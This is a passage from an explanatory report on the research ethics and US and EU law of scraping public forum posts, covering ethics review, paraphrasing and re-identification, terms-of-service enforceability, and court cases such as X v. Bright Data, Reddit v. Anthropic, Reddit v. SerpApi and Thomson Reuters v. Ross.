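Boards can also treat similar projects differently. Two studies from September 2026 used public Reddit posts about teenagers and AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. The review process for *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* found that the work was not human-subjects research, while the board for *What Parents Can See* reviewed and approved the project.

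The decision mattered less than one might expect because the first team added its own safeguards. It treated the posts as sensitive, since some writers may have been minors disclosing self-harm or suicidal thoughts. It reworded quotations and left out usernames, links and the exact names of the communities. The second team pointed out that seeking consent would have meant contacting many minors about sensitive disclosures, which can also do harm.

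Gliniecka observes in *The ethics of publicly available data research* that some researchers who get an exemption from a board start collecting data without thinking further about ethics. Gliniecka attributes this partly to a lack of coherent guidelines, and not always to negligence.

### How recent studies explain their choices

In *Turning to Online Forums for Legal Information* (2025), Kyi, Santos and colleagues studied how developers and business owners ask strangers about European data protection law. They collected 319 posts that mentioned "legitimate interests", one of the legal grounds for using personal data. Of these, 203 came from Law Stack Exchange, 106 from Reddit and 10 from Stack Overflow. They used forums partly because few people in industry would discuss their company's data practices in an interview.

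That reluctance also explains the risk to posters, who could get themselves or their employers into legal trouble. Kyi and colleagues left out usernames and links, even though Stack Exchange, which runs two of the three sites, prefers researchers to credit posts. They also reworded the quotations and sometimes changed the details of situations that might identify someone, which researchers call ethical fabrication.

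Kyi and colleagues name their search phrase and the public copy of Stack Exchange's data they searched, so anyone can run the same search and get roughly the same 213 posts. Rewording the posts therefore hides only which poster wrote what. The same search also lets a sceptical reader check the general findings without any links.

*What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (2023), a study of passwords and keys that developers had left in their code, made the opposite choice on sites from the same company. The researchers linked every quotation to the original post because they read Stack Exchange's rules as requiring credit by direct link. Their subject was almost as sensitive, since a question about an exposed key may point to the company that exposed it.

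Naganawa (2026), in *Content associations with answer selection and engagement*, concluded that the research needed no ethical approval because it used public, anonymised content and involved no contact with posters. Naganawa searched Yahoo! Chiebukuro, a Japanese question-and-answer site, for "logistics" and scraped 40,871 questions and 78,641 answers and replies to test which nouns appear in the answers that askers choose as best. The study kept no usernames or poster IDs, reproduced no posts and reported only statistics.

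This is a good argument for a study of word counts, but the safeguards have gaps. Naganawa kept the identifier of each post, which usually leads back to the page. The nouns in the results include "husband", "salary" and "harassment", so the search also brought in more personal material than its subject suggests. Naganawa does not mention the site's terms in the ethics declarations, although the scraper searched one day at a time to avoid a cap on search results. Naganawa also declares that the study generated and analysed no datasets, which is hard to reconcile with almost 120,000 scraped posts.

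Wang, Reiter and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, paid more attention to the platforms' rules. They analysed 79,286 posts and comments about machine translation from Reddit, Facebook, Bluesky and Mastodon, collected through each platform's official channels and under its terms. They released no raw text or user identifiers and promised not to quote anything identifiable. However, the paper includes eight short remarks in quotation marks. The remarks are harmless, but if the wording is exact, a search may find the posts.

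Official channels also limit what a team can study. Wang and colleagues left out the platform X, noting that it ended free access through its data interface in 2023. If researchers use only official channels, a vendor that offers none could keep its forum out of their studies, including studies of the vendor's own faults.

### Crediting a poster or protecting them

Kyi and colleagues protected the people they quoted, while the study of leaked passwords credited them. Support forums make this choice harder because one post can call for both. Suppose a customer writes the following on a vendor's forum (the post is invented):

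> Since the 4.2 update our dental practice loses every booking made after 6 pm. I installed it without asking my manager. Setting the cache timeout to 30 fixes it for now.

Other customers need to know about the fault described in the post, and the author deserves credit for the fix. The sentence about the manager could get the author into trouble. A researcher who wants to use the post has four main options.

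| Option | What the study prints | Cost in verifiability | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote with link | The post and its address | None while the page stays online | High: the username and the author's other posts are a click away |
| Quote without link | The post alone | Small: readers must search for the wording | Almost as high, because the manager can run the same search |
| Paraphrase | An update made a small business lose evening bookings, and changing a cache setting helped | High: readers must trust the rewording | Lower, depending on how much the researcher changed |
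| Counts only | 37 of 400 threads about the update reported lost bookings | High, unless readers can see the labelled posts | Lowest, unless the group is tiny |

Quoting without a link is the hardest option to defend. Reagle searched for 41 quotations that three Reddit studies had printed word for word without usernames, and found 38 of them. The customer in the example would lose the credit for the fix and gain very little protection. Quoting without a link would protect people better on a forum behind a login, like the one Bouma closed, because search engines couldn't read the posts.

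Exact quotation is much more common than reported paraphrase in research on Reddit. Reagle cites a review of 727 Reddit studies published between 2010 and May 2020, in which 28.5% used exact quotes and 2.5% reported paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing hides the source of a quotation only if researchers do it thoroughly. Reagle also checked 19 studies whose researchers said they had reworded their quotations, and found at least one original post for 11 of them. One team had added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase, and another had only slightly changed the punctuation. Reagle found no original posts for a team that had tested its own rewording, one that had rewritten heavily, or those that had drawn on a dozen or more communities.

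A study of a vendor forum usually covers a single community, so naming the vendor tells people where to search. Support posts also contain many version numbers, error messages and names of settings. These details are easy to search for because they are rare, but they are also the evidence. In the example, a researcher could change the dental practice to a hair salon without affecting the finding, but changing 4.2 to 4.1 would make it false.

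The protection that paraphrasing gives also depends on how people search. Reagle used ordinary search tools, which look mainly for matching words. The embeddings in Julep's table allow searches by meaning, so someone who has a careful paraphrase of a post on OpenAI's forum could use them to look for the original. Nobody seems to have tested how often this would work.

A paraphrase can also mislead readers about what the person wrote. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of faults in software that writes doctors' notes, handles this well by rewording long excerpts from Reddit and removing the quotation marks. Kyi and colleagues kept the quotation marks around reworded text and explained the change in their methods, but a reader who skips to the results could miss that explanation.

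Researchers can treat each part of the post differently. They could include the fault in their count, leave out the manager, and ask the author for permission to quote the fix with their name and a link to the post. They would need to warn the author that the link also leads to the sentence about the manager. If the author doesn't reply, researchers can keep the fault in the count and omit the quotation. Reviewers who want to check the count could see the posts under an agreement not to share them.

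### Who checks the collector

The main criticism of this approach is that collectors judge their own projects, which they want to go ahead. *Public perceptions of AI in healthcare*, a study of Reddit posts, classified itself as outside human-subjects research, arguing in part that Reddit's user agreement meant users had already consented to third-party access. It adds that following the rules doesn't settle every ethical question. But accepting an agreement is weak evidence that people expect to be studied, as the 2016 survey of Twitter users suggests.

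Reviews of published papers give the critics some support. In the review of 727 Reddit studies, 86.1% did not mention an ethics board or ethics review. Most of the others noted that they were exempt, and Reagle points out that it is unclear whether a board had decided this or the authors had. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 108 health studies based on social media posts:

- 64 had sought ethics review, counting those that received an exemption
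- 14 said that they did not need approval, and 30 did not mention it
- 14 had explicitly obtained informed consent
- 76 included users' posts, and 52 of these quoted them word for word

In a review of 108 studies, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in how often papers reported ethics approval between journals with rules for such research and journals without them. The result was close to the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.08), so the rules may have had an effect that the review was too small to confirm.

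Research on software developers, which is closer to vendor forums, may address ethics less well. *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025) cites a review of more than 100 papers from 2006 to 2021 that analysed developers' data. Only a few of those papers discussed ethics or anonymisation among their limitations. *Remember the Human* (Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 134 papers on Reddit that do discuss ethics and found gaps in their discussions.

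These figures reflect only what researchers reported, and some researchers may have taken precautions they did not mention. None of the reviews is about vendor forums, and none appears to have counted how often papers mention a site's terms.

Researchers with good intentions can still make mistakes. Reagle interviewed ten of the researchers who wrote the Reddit studies and found that errors occurred when several people worked on a paper or revised it for a journal. One study had a policy of quoting only people who used throwaway accounts, yet it quoted a few who had explained why they were not using one.

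Supporters of case-by-case judgement can reply that applying a fixed rule also takes judgement. Under a ban on identifying posters, for example, someone must still decide whether a paraphrase hides the poster's identity well enough. Outside approval isn't a guarantee, since Harvard's board approved the Facebook dataset that Zimmer criticised. Reagle was not aware of any case in which a research report had harmed someone it drew on, although such harm could easily go unreported.

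Researchers can make their judgement easier for others to check. He et al. (2025), in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, were allowed to exempt their study of job seekers' Reddit posts from review, but they still asked the ethics committee for informal advice. They paraphrased every quotation, searched Google and Reddit to see whether the new wording led back to the original, and repeated the searches as they revised. They also plan to share a summary with the community they studied. A team studying a vendor forum could do all of this with little extra work, and outsiders could repeat the searches, as Reagle did.

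This reply is fairly convincing for published research but much weaker for companies, which may have no ethics board and no journal to satisfy. Julep at least published its data and methods. A company that copies a forum to train its own model may publish nothing, and then nobody outside can check its safeguards.

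## Whether a forum's terms and technical barriers bind collectors

A forum operator that objects to being copied can sue, whatever the collector decided about ethics. In the US, it could claim that the collector broke a contract, accessed a computer without authorisation, overloaded the servers or bypassed a technical barrier, though federal copyright law may defeat some of those claims. Courts have developed most of this law in disputes over LinkedIn, X and Reddit, where far more money is at stake than on a vendor forum.

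Most of the rulings came early in a case, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. A company that succeeds at this stage can continue its suit but still has to prove what happened.

### Agreeing by clicking and by browsing

Terms of service bind a visitor as a contract only if the visitor agreed to them. California courts recognise four kinds of online agreement, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable*. In a clickwrap, the visitor ticks a box or presses a button to accept the terms. A scrollwrap makes the visitor scroll through the text first. In a sign-in wrap, a notice near the sign-up button tells visitors they accept the terms by creating an account. A browsewrap is only a link, often at the foot of the page, to terms that supposedly bind anyone who uses the site.

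Courts usually enforce clickwraps but seldom enforce browsewraps unless the visitor knew about the terms or could hardly have missed them. Sign-in wraps fall in between, and judges decide those cases by looking closely at how the screen presents the terms.

A ruling on xAI's chatbot, Grok, shows how closely courts can examine whether users had notice of a company's terms. Austin Skaggs sued xAI in May 2026, alleging that Grok had disclosed users' private information. xAI tried to move the case to Texas under a clause in its terms. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on 13 August because Skaggs "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of the clause, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*.

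In *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman describes the two screens Freeman examined. The sign-up screen offered four ways to register, with the notice about terms at the bottom. Above the notice was a line for people who already had an account, and Freeman reasoned that a new user would stop reading there. The link was white, surrounded by light grey text on a black background. On the chat screen, the box for typing a question was in the top third of the page, and the notice was far below it, after a lot of empty space.

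Freeman thought Skaggs should have expected some terms, since he had opened an optional account and used it repeatedly, but that did not make up for the poor notice. Goldman expects xAI to appeal and thinks the company could easily have fixed the screens.

The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states, took a similar approach on 31 August to the checkout page of SimpliSafe, which sells home alarms. The page had a disclosure beside one order button and a second disclosure at the bottom. SimpliSafe could not show which one its customers had seen, so the court judged the page by the weaker one, and SimpliSafe lost. But in *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC*, a judge in the Northern District of California held a customer to the terms of a fitness-booking service because its notice was clear enough.

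A forum operator would need to show what its sign-up page looked like on the day the collector joined. However, a collector who claimed never to have noticed the terms would be less convincing than Skaggs, because a judge is unlikely to believe this of someone who wrote a crawler for the forum, and perhaps a paper about it.

Terms may be harder to enforce if the operator can change them at any time. Goldman also reports a Fourth Circuit decision of 11 August 2026 about a website where tenants paid their rent. Tenants had to tick a box accepting the terms, but the company could rewrite them at any time and bind anyone who visited afterwards. For that reason, a majority of the judges, applying Maryland law, refused to enforce the arbitration clause. An operator that quietly added a ban on AI training to its forum's terms might face the same objection.

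Anyone can read a public forum without an account, so logged-out collectors never reach a sign-up screen. The operator can rely only on a browsewrap, unless it finds some other agreement. It might send the collector the terms, which would at least end any dispute about whether the collector knew of them. It might also point to an account the collector opened for another purpose. For example, a developer who pays for OpenAI's models has probably accepted OpenAI's general terms, even if they read the forum logged out.

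X tried this argument against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. X argued that Bright Data had accepted X's terms when it registered an account in February 2016 to promote its products. In the first of two orders titled *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California noted that X had not accused Bright Data of scraping through that account or any other.

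Meta had already lost a similar case against Bright Data. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen found that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public data while logged out, according to Proskauer, the law firm that represented Bright Data. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms. The Discourse template's ban on automation has no exception for logged-out users, so a collector who once joined a forum to ask a question might still break the terms by crawling it without signing in.

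### hiQ and computer-access law

An operator might prefer to sue for unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because it would not have to show that the collector had agreed to its terms. But the claim is weak for pages that anyone can open, mainly because of hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn.

hiQ analysed workers' public LinkedIn profiles and sold the results to employers. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ went to court to keep its access. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit concluded that the law against unauthorised access probably did not apply. As Alsup quotes the ruling, the public parts of websites "lack limitations on access" and are open to anyone with a browser. The court also worried that if companies could decide who may use public data that they don't own, they could create "information monopolies".

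hiQ nevertheless lost in the end. The Ninth Circuit had decided only whether hiQ could keep its access while the case continued. The district court later blocked hiQ from scraping LinkedIn, partly because of the user agreement, as Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) recounts. hiQ had also paid contractors who viewed profiles through fake accounts, which made it hard to argue that it was merely a member of the public with a browser. In December 2022 it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

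Reading a public page probably isn't computer trespass, but someone who has agreed not to scrape the page can still breach that agreement by scraping it. The two halves of the case are therefore consistent, although Techdirt's Mike Masnick calls the resulting law "a near total mess".

A logged-out collector on OpenAI's forum would be in much the same position as hiQ was when it read public profiles, but a collector on the LLBLGen Pro forum would not, because Bouma now requires a login, which limits access. The hiQ ruling binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, and that court may refine it in Amazon's suit against the AI search company Perplexity, which had reached it by April 2026, when EFF (2026) filed a brief.

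### Preemption and the extra element

Forum operators often don't own the posts, so they can't sue over copyright in them and have only state-law claims, such as breach of contract. Federal copyright law can preempt those claims too, because it overrides state law that protects equivalent rights. This keeps states and companies from creating rival copyright systems.

Under Section 301 of the Copyright Act, copyright law displaces a state claim if both the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to one that copyright gives an author, such as the right to make copies (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). A claim survives if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

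If a forum operator sues a collector for copying 10,000 threads against its terms, it is complaining about copying, which copyright law already governs. If it sues because the collector's script kept customers off the forum for a day, it has to prove damage to its servers, which no copyright owner has to prove. Most real complaints combine the two.

Copyright law can also displace a claim that passes the Section 301 test, known as express preemption. An article on JD Supra describes a separate doctrine, conflict preemption, which applies when enforcing a state-law right would undermine the purpose of copyright law. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, argues that conflict preemption lets a judge avoid a series of Ninth Circuit decisions in which contract claims survived the Section 301 test.

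### X against Bright Data

X's terms let users keep ownership of their posts and gave X a non-exclusive licence, so users could also license them to others. The terms also banned scraping, while X sold access to the posts through its own data interface. X sued Bright Data in July 2023. Judge Alsup treated the case as two complaints, one about access to X's computers and the other about copying and selling posts, and dismissed both in May 2024.

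Judge Alsup found no harm to support X's complaint about access. Under California law, a company can sue over interference with its equipment (trespass to chattels) only if the interference impairs the equipment or deprives the company of its use for a substantial time. X had merely restated this requirement. Alsup would not assume that a scraper burdens a server more than a person does, because a scraper may request one file where a person's browser requests dozens.

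X's claim about copying failed because of conflict preemption. X did not own its users' posts, yet it wanted to decide who could copy them. Alsup thought this would interfere with the users' right to permit or refuse copying, other people's right to make fair use of the posts, and the public's freedom to use facts. Courthouse News quotes him as calling what X wanted "de facto copyright ownership". Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) called the reasoning arguably a significant departure from many years of decisions about the extra element.

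After X alleged more facts, Alsup let the access claims proceed in November. According to his second order, the Northern District of California's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), X alleged that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its traffic overall, but 10% to 20% at some moments and 99% of requests to some parts of the site. X said they also fetched old material that it kept in slower storage, the same pattern that Wikimedia found. It blamed scrapers for intermittent server failures and said it spent more than $100 million a year on extra capacity.

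X also alleged that scraping on this scale required fake accounts and millions of rotating network addresses, which hid from X that one company was making all the requests. Alsup thought this, if proven, could count as deceptive conduct under California's unfair competition law. For the purposes of that motion, Bright Data did not dispute that it could be one of those responsible if scrapers in general had damaged X's servers.

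The copying claims failed again. Alsup compared X to a historian who fills a manuscript with other people's quotations and facts. If a second historian takes only the quotations and facts, the first may be able to sue over unlawful access to the manuscript, but not over the copying.

X also argued that it was protecting its users. It could not make sure that posts deleted from its site were also deleted from Bright Data's copies, which it said stopped it from meeting its duties under California privacy law. Alsup replied that such concerns might support a privacy claim, but X had not brought one. He had concluded in May that X was content for others to copy the posts "so long as it gets paid".

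In April 2025 Alsup allowed most of Bright Data's counterclaims that X was creating an illegal monopoly over public data, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025). Two months later the companies told him that they had agreed in principle to settle, according to MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025). The dispute never reached an appeals court, so the two orders are persuasive authority that other judges don't have to follow.

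### Reddit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court on 4 June 2025 over the use of Reddit posts to train Claude models, according to the law firm Crowell. It made five state-law claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. Federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over copyright, so the judge had to apply the preemption test to decide which court should hear the case.

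Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to state court on 30 March 2026. She accepted that copyright covers material such as posts, but found that every claim had an extra element beyond copyright infringement. Reddit alleged that Anthropic had broken its rules on how and why visitors may access the site, strained its servers, made misrepresentations and interfered with the privacy promises Reddit had made to users. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) notes that the alleged bypassing of technical safeguards was enough to save the unjust enrichment claim from preemption by copyright law.

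The order decided only where the case would be heard. Rijo points out that it can still read like a verdict, since Thompson wrote that Anthropic was "contractually bound" by Reddit's user agreement. Thompson was relying on Reddit's allegations, and Anthropic's lawyer described the contract at the hearing as "an allegation of a bargain". Federal judges also favour the state court when they doubt whether a case should be moved, so Anthropic had the harder task.

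At the same hearing, the lawyer agreed with Thompson that the user agreement lets bots onto Reddit but forbids scraping. That concession may help Anthropic, because a rule that lets bots visit pages but not take the text looks more like a rule about copying.

In June, Anthropic again argued in state court that copyright law preempts Reddit's suit, which it described as being about "copying and training on user content" (MLex, *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues*, 2026). Judge Harold Kahn heard almost two hours of argument on 12 August (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). Miller thought Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument, though he gave no sign of how he would rule (*Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, 2026). No decision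 was publicly known by early December.

| | X v. Bright Data | Reddit v. Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge had to decide | Whether X had stated valid claims | Whether the case belonged in federal court |
| Kind of preemption | Mainly conflict with the purpose of copyright law | Extra-element test |
| Claims about copying | Preempted, in May and again in November 2024 | Not separated from the other claims |
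| Claims about access | Dismissed for lack of harm, then revived | Not preempted |
| Platform's privacy argument | Rejected, because X had brought no privacy claim | Accepted as part of the extra element |
| Latest known step | Settlement in principle, June 2025 | Hearing in state court, August 2026 |

For a vendor forum, the most interesting difference between the cases is privacy. Reddit sells access to its users' posts, as X does, so Kahn could decide that Reddit also cares mainly about payment. A vendor that has never sold its forum's posts would be more believable when it objects on its customers' behalf, especially if it had promised them something specific, such as the removal of deleted posts.

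### Getting round technical barriers

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids people to bypass technology that controls access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Reddit has used the section to challenge scraping that took place outside its own site.

In October 2025 Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a tool for scraping Google's search results, and Perplexity, which used the tool to collect snippets of Reddit posts for its answers. Reddit alleged that SerpApi imitated human visitors to defeat SearchGuard, the system that protects Google's results by testing whether a visitor is a person. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) also alleged that Perplexity's use of Reddit material rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

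Perplexity argued that it could not be liable for merely buying scraped data and that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let most of the DMCA claims go ahead, for reasons explained in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

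The companies argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any person may read. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing it to a door that uses facial recognition to open for residents and not for other visitors. On his reading, a page that any person may read can still be closed to machines. Alsup, applying a different law, had written in May 2024 that tests for bots and limits on requests did not make X's posts any less public.

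Engelmayer also held that Reddit could sue although it doesn't own most of the posts, because the DMCA gives a claim to "any person injured". Reddit's injuries included lost licensing income and harm to its reputation. He paid particular attention to Reddit's delete feature, which he thought helps people talk frankly about subjects such as addiction and fertility. Scraping defeats that feature because a copy can keep posts that users later delete. At least some of the snippets were long enough to qualify for copyright.

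Section 1201 covers only barriers that the copyright owners have authorised. Engelmayer found that broad permission was enough, and Reddit could cite its users' licence and its contract with Google. Google lost on this point in its own suit against SerpApi in California because it had not described the terms of its licences. Internet Cases, a law blog, suggests that businesses with clear documents about access and protection will be better placed to bring such claims.

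Reddit lost some claims as well. Engelmayer dismissed one under a part of Section 1201 about technology that restricts what people do with a work after they get it, because SearchGuard controls only access. He also dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition as preempted, finding that getting round a barrier did not make them different in kind from copyright claims. Four months earlier Thompson, also a federal judge, had reached the opposite conclusion about Reddit's unjust enrichment claim against Anthropic, though under a different state's law.

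### Three collectors on a Discourse forum

Suppose a vendor in California runs its forum on Discourse with the template terms, and three people each copy all of its threads.

The first collector signs up for an account and runs a script while logged in. If the notice on the sign-up page was clear, there is a contract, and the template's terms forbid the script. Preemption is unlikely to save this collector entirely, since the ban concerns how visitors use the site. But the vendor would have difficulty showing harm. In May 2024, Alsup dismissed X's contract claim over access because X had shown no damage. A slow crawl does no damage, and a vendor that doesn't sell access to its forum has lost no fees. The vendor could still close the account, and perhaps obtain an order to stop.

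Another collector never logs in and requests the ".json" address of each discussion. The software returns that data to anybody, so computer-access law probably doesn't apply, at least in the western states. Requesting an address that the server answers freely doesn't bypass a barrier either, even if the script ignores robots.txt. The vendor could claim breach of contract if it proved that the collector knew about the terms, and a letter would help to prove that. But if it complained about the copying itself, it would face the objection that defeated X, and its position would be weaker than X's because the template gives the operator a narrower licence.

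This collector has the strongest legal position of the three. That position weakens if the script runs fast enough to slow the forum for customers. A forum like EN World, which went offline under heavy bot traffic, could claim the kind of damage that X eventually alleged, but it would still have to prove whose bots they were.

The last collector makes so many requests that the forum blocks its network address, then switches to new addresses and uses software to pass the test for bots. This is much riskier because the collector can no longer claim to have had permission, a judge might see the disguise as deception, and the DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing a barrier, without proof of loss. The collector could have avoided these risks by slowing down to stay within the forum's limit.

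Even here the vendor must show that the copyright owners authorised the barrier. Reddit had a broad licence from its users. The Discourse template's licence is for showing posts to other users, and a collector could argue that this does not include restricting access to them. A vendor could avoid this problem by suing over posts written by its own employees, since it normally owns those. Reddit also relied partly on its own posts.

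Someone who downloads the finished dataset from Hugging Face has done none of these things. Engelmayer kept Perplexity in the case because Reddit had alleged that Perplexity itself ran the queries. He did not hold that merely possessing scraped text breaks the law.

### The EU and the UK

Operators can rely more on contracts under European law. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice took close to the opposite view from Alsup's in a dispute between Ryanair and PR Aviation, a price-comparison site that had ticked a box accepting Ryanair's terms against scraping. The court held that if neither copyright nor the EU's separate database right protects a collection of data, the owner may still restrict its use by contract.

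The database right has no American equivalent. It protects whoever invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database, and an operator could use it against a collector who had never agreed to any terms. A vendor whose customers write the posts for free might find the investment hard to prove, although it could cite its moderation work.

Researchers have one advantage in Europe, where the EU's 2019 copyright directive does not let a contract prevent research organisations from mining text they may lawfully access. UK law has a similar rule for non-commercial research. A university team studying accessibility complaints on Cursor's forum could rely on these rules, but a company like Julep could not.

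### Why no vendor's case has tested this

No vendor is known to have sued anyone for copying its support forum. The Discourse template sends most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so some could have gone unnoticed. A better explanation is probably that suing isn't worth the legal fees. X and Reddit were defending businesses that sell data, while a vendor would only be protecting a support forum.

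A vendor that sued a critic would also risk bad publicity and an early defeat. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped tweets for its research, alleging that it had broken X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 on free-speech grounds, Courthouse News reported. Researchers who publish a vendor's faults could try the same defence, but a company that trains a rival product on the posts would find it much harder to use.

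## Whether copying posts infringes copyright

Copyright binds people who never agreed to a forum's terms, including logged-out collectors and anyone who downloads the finished dataset. But customers own most of the copyright in a vendor forum, so the vendor, the party most likely to complain, often has no copyright claim.

Whether a collector infringes customers' copyright depends on how the collector uses their posts. Copying posts to count complaints is much easier to defend than publishing them in full, and training a model on them falls somewhere in between.

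### Who owns a post

Copyright arises as soon as someone writes something original, without notice or registration, and the standard for originality is low. A good recent test for short texts is Thomson Reuters v. Ross, which the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided on 29 September 2026. Ross, a legal research start-up, had used headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a court's decision.

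In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the judges found Westlaw's headnotes original, even though its editors generally follow the court's own language and keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The editors had to decide which issue to cover, which facts to include and how to put the point briefly, and the judges found a minimal "creative spark" in these decisions (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

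A customer who writes a paragraph about a fault chooses how to explain it, so most posts longer than a sentence or two probably have copyright protection. A reply like "Same here, any news?" does not. Copyright also doesn't cover the facts in a post, so anyone may report that a longer cache timeout fixes a bug, as long as they use their own words.

When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright doesn't protect the wording, because that would in effect protect the idea. Lawyers call this merger, and it probably covers many one-line fixes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. If that is right, short technical answers have less protection than the ruling suggests.

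Posters don't own the copyright in some of what they paste, such as code from work. A program generates an error log, so a customer who copies the log into a thread has no copyright in it. Under US law, nobody owns the copyright in a ChatGPT answer that has no human authorship. A long post that is mostly log output may contain only two sentences protected by copyright.

The operator's licence is usually non-exclusive. Discourse's original drafts made it non-exclusive even in the version that let the operator do whatever it liked with posts. Under the US Copyright Act, only the owner of an exclusive right can sue for infringement, so a vendor with a non-exclusive licence can't sue a collector for copying its customers' posts. It can sue over posts that its own employees wrote as part of their jobs. It may also be unable to license the customers' posts to others, as is the case under the rewritten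 Discourse template.

Posters can sue, but they have little reason to. US authors must register a work with the Copyright Office before they can sue over it. If they register only after the copying began, they generally can't claim the statutory damages that make small cases worthwhile, and must prove what they lost or what the copier earned from the work. Few people could show that the copying of their question about rate limits cost them money. No court appears to have ruled on copying posts from a vendor forum, so the closest guidance comes from cases about books, news articles and legal databases.

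### Fair use and copying for analysis

Fair use is the main defence in the US for copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors together:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose
- the nature of the original work, since copying factual writing is easier to justify than copying fiction
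- how much of the work the copier took
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

These factors generally favour copying a forum to study it. The collector's purpose differs from the customers', the posts are mostly factual, and nobody would read a chart of bug reports in place of a thread. The collector copies whole posts, but courts have accepted this where the public can't access the full text. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the New York litigation against OpenAI, traces this through two decades of cases about technology that must copy works to analyse them. In Sag's summary, copying is fair if it doesn't communicate the author's original expression to a new audience and does no significant harm to the market.

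A.V. v. iParadigms, from 2009, is probably the most useful of these cases for a forum. High-school students sued the company behind Turnitin for keeping their essays to check other students' work for plagiarism, and the Fourth Circuit found this to be fair use. The students resemble forum posters more than novelists do, because they wrote for a practical purpose and had no plans to sell the text.

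Hou and colleagues' crawl of OpenAI's forum fits this pattern insofar as they sorted the topics and reported percentages. Julep's sentiment charts also fit, even though Julep is a company.

Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in the same litigation that earlier fair use decisions may be instructive but don't dictate the result, even for similar technology. However, its brief is about generative AI, which produces new text, so its argument poses little threat to a researcher who counts complaints.

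### Publishing the full text

Julep's published table is harder to defend than its charts because it gives the posts themselves to a new audience. In Google Books, the best known of the cases Sag relies on, people could search whole books but see only snippets, whereas anyone can read every post in full in Julep's table.

Even word-for-word copying can be fair use. In April 2026 the Third Circuit found that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, had probably made fair use of technical standards that it republished in full. Lawmakers had written those standards into the codes, and UpCodes served the distinct purpose of telling people "only what the law is". But Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* points out that the outcome depended on the standards body's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its market.

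A collector could similarly argue that a dataset doesn't harm the market for the posts, because posters don't sell them and people with a broken product will still go to the forum for help. The argument about purpose is weaker, because the public doesn't need the exact words of a billing complaint as it needs the exact words of the law. Checking Julep's labels does require the text, but that doesn't justify publishing it to everyone.

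A collector could avoid most of the copyright problem by publishing each post's URL with its labels instead of its text. Anyone could then check a label by opening the page, unless the poster or vendor had deleted it.

Removing usernames may breach another part of the DMCA, which forbids people to remove copyright management information, including the author's name, if they know or should know that this will enable or hide infringement. Programmers relied on this rule when they sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over tools that allegedly reproduced their code without credit. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected their claim about the tools' output. Judge Eric Miller (2026) reasoned in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the tools create new works that never contained the programmers' names, so they remove nothing.

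The programmers had also argued that the companies broke the rule at the input stage, but the court declined to consider this because the programmers had forfeited the argument. It matters to collectors because they may remove names while preparing a dataset, as Julep did. Julep would have a good defence, because it replaced the names with codes for privacy and kept a link to every original post, which suggests it was not trying to hide infringement. A collector who drops both the names and the links would have a weaker defence.

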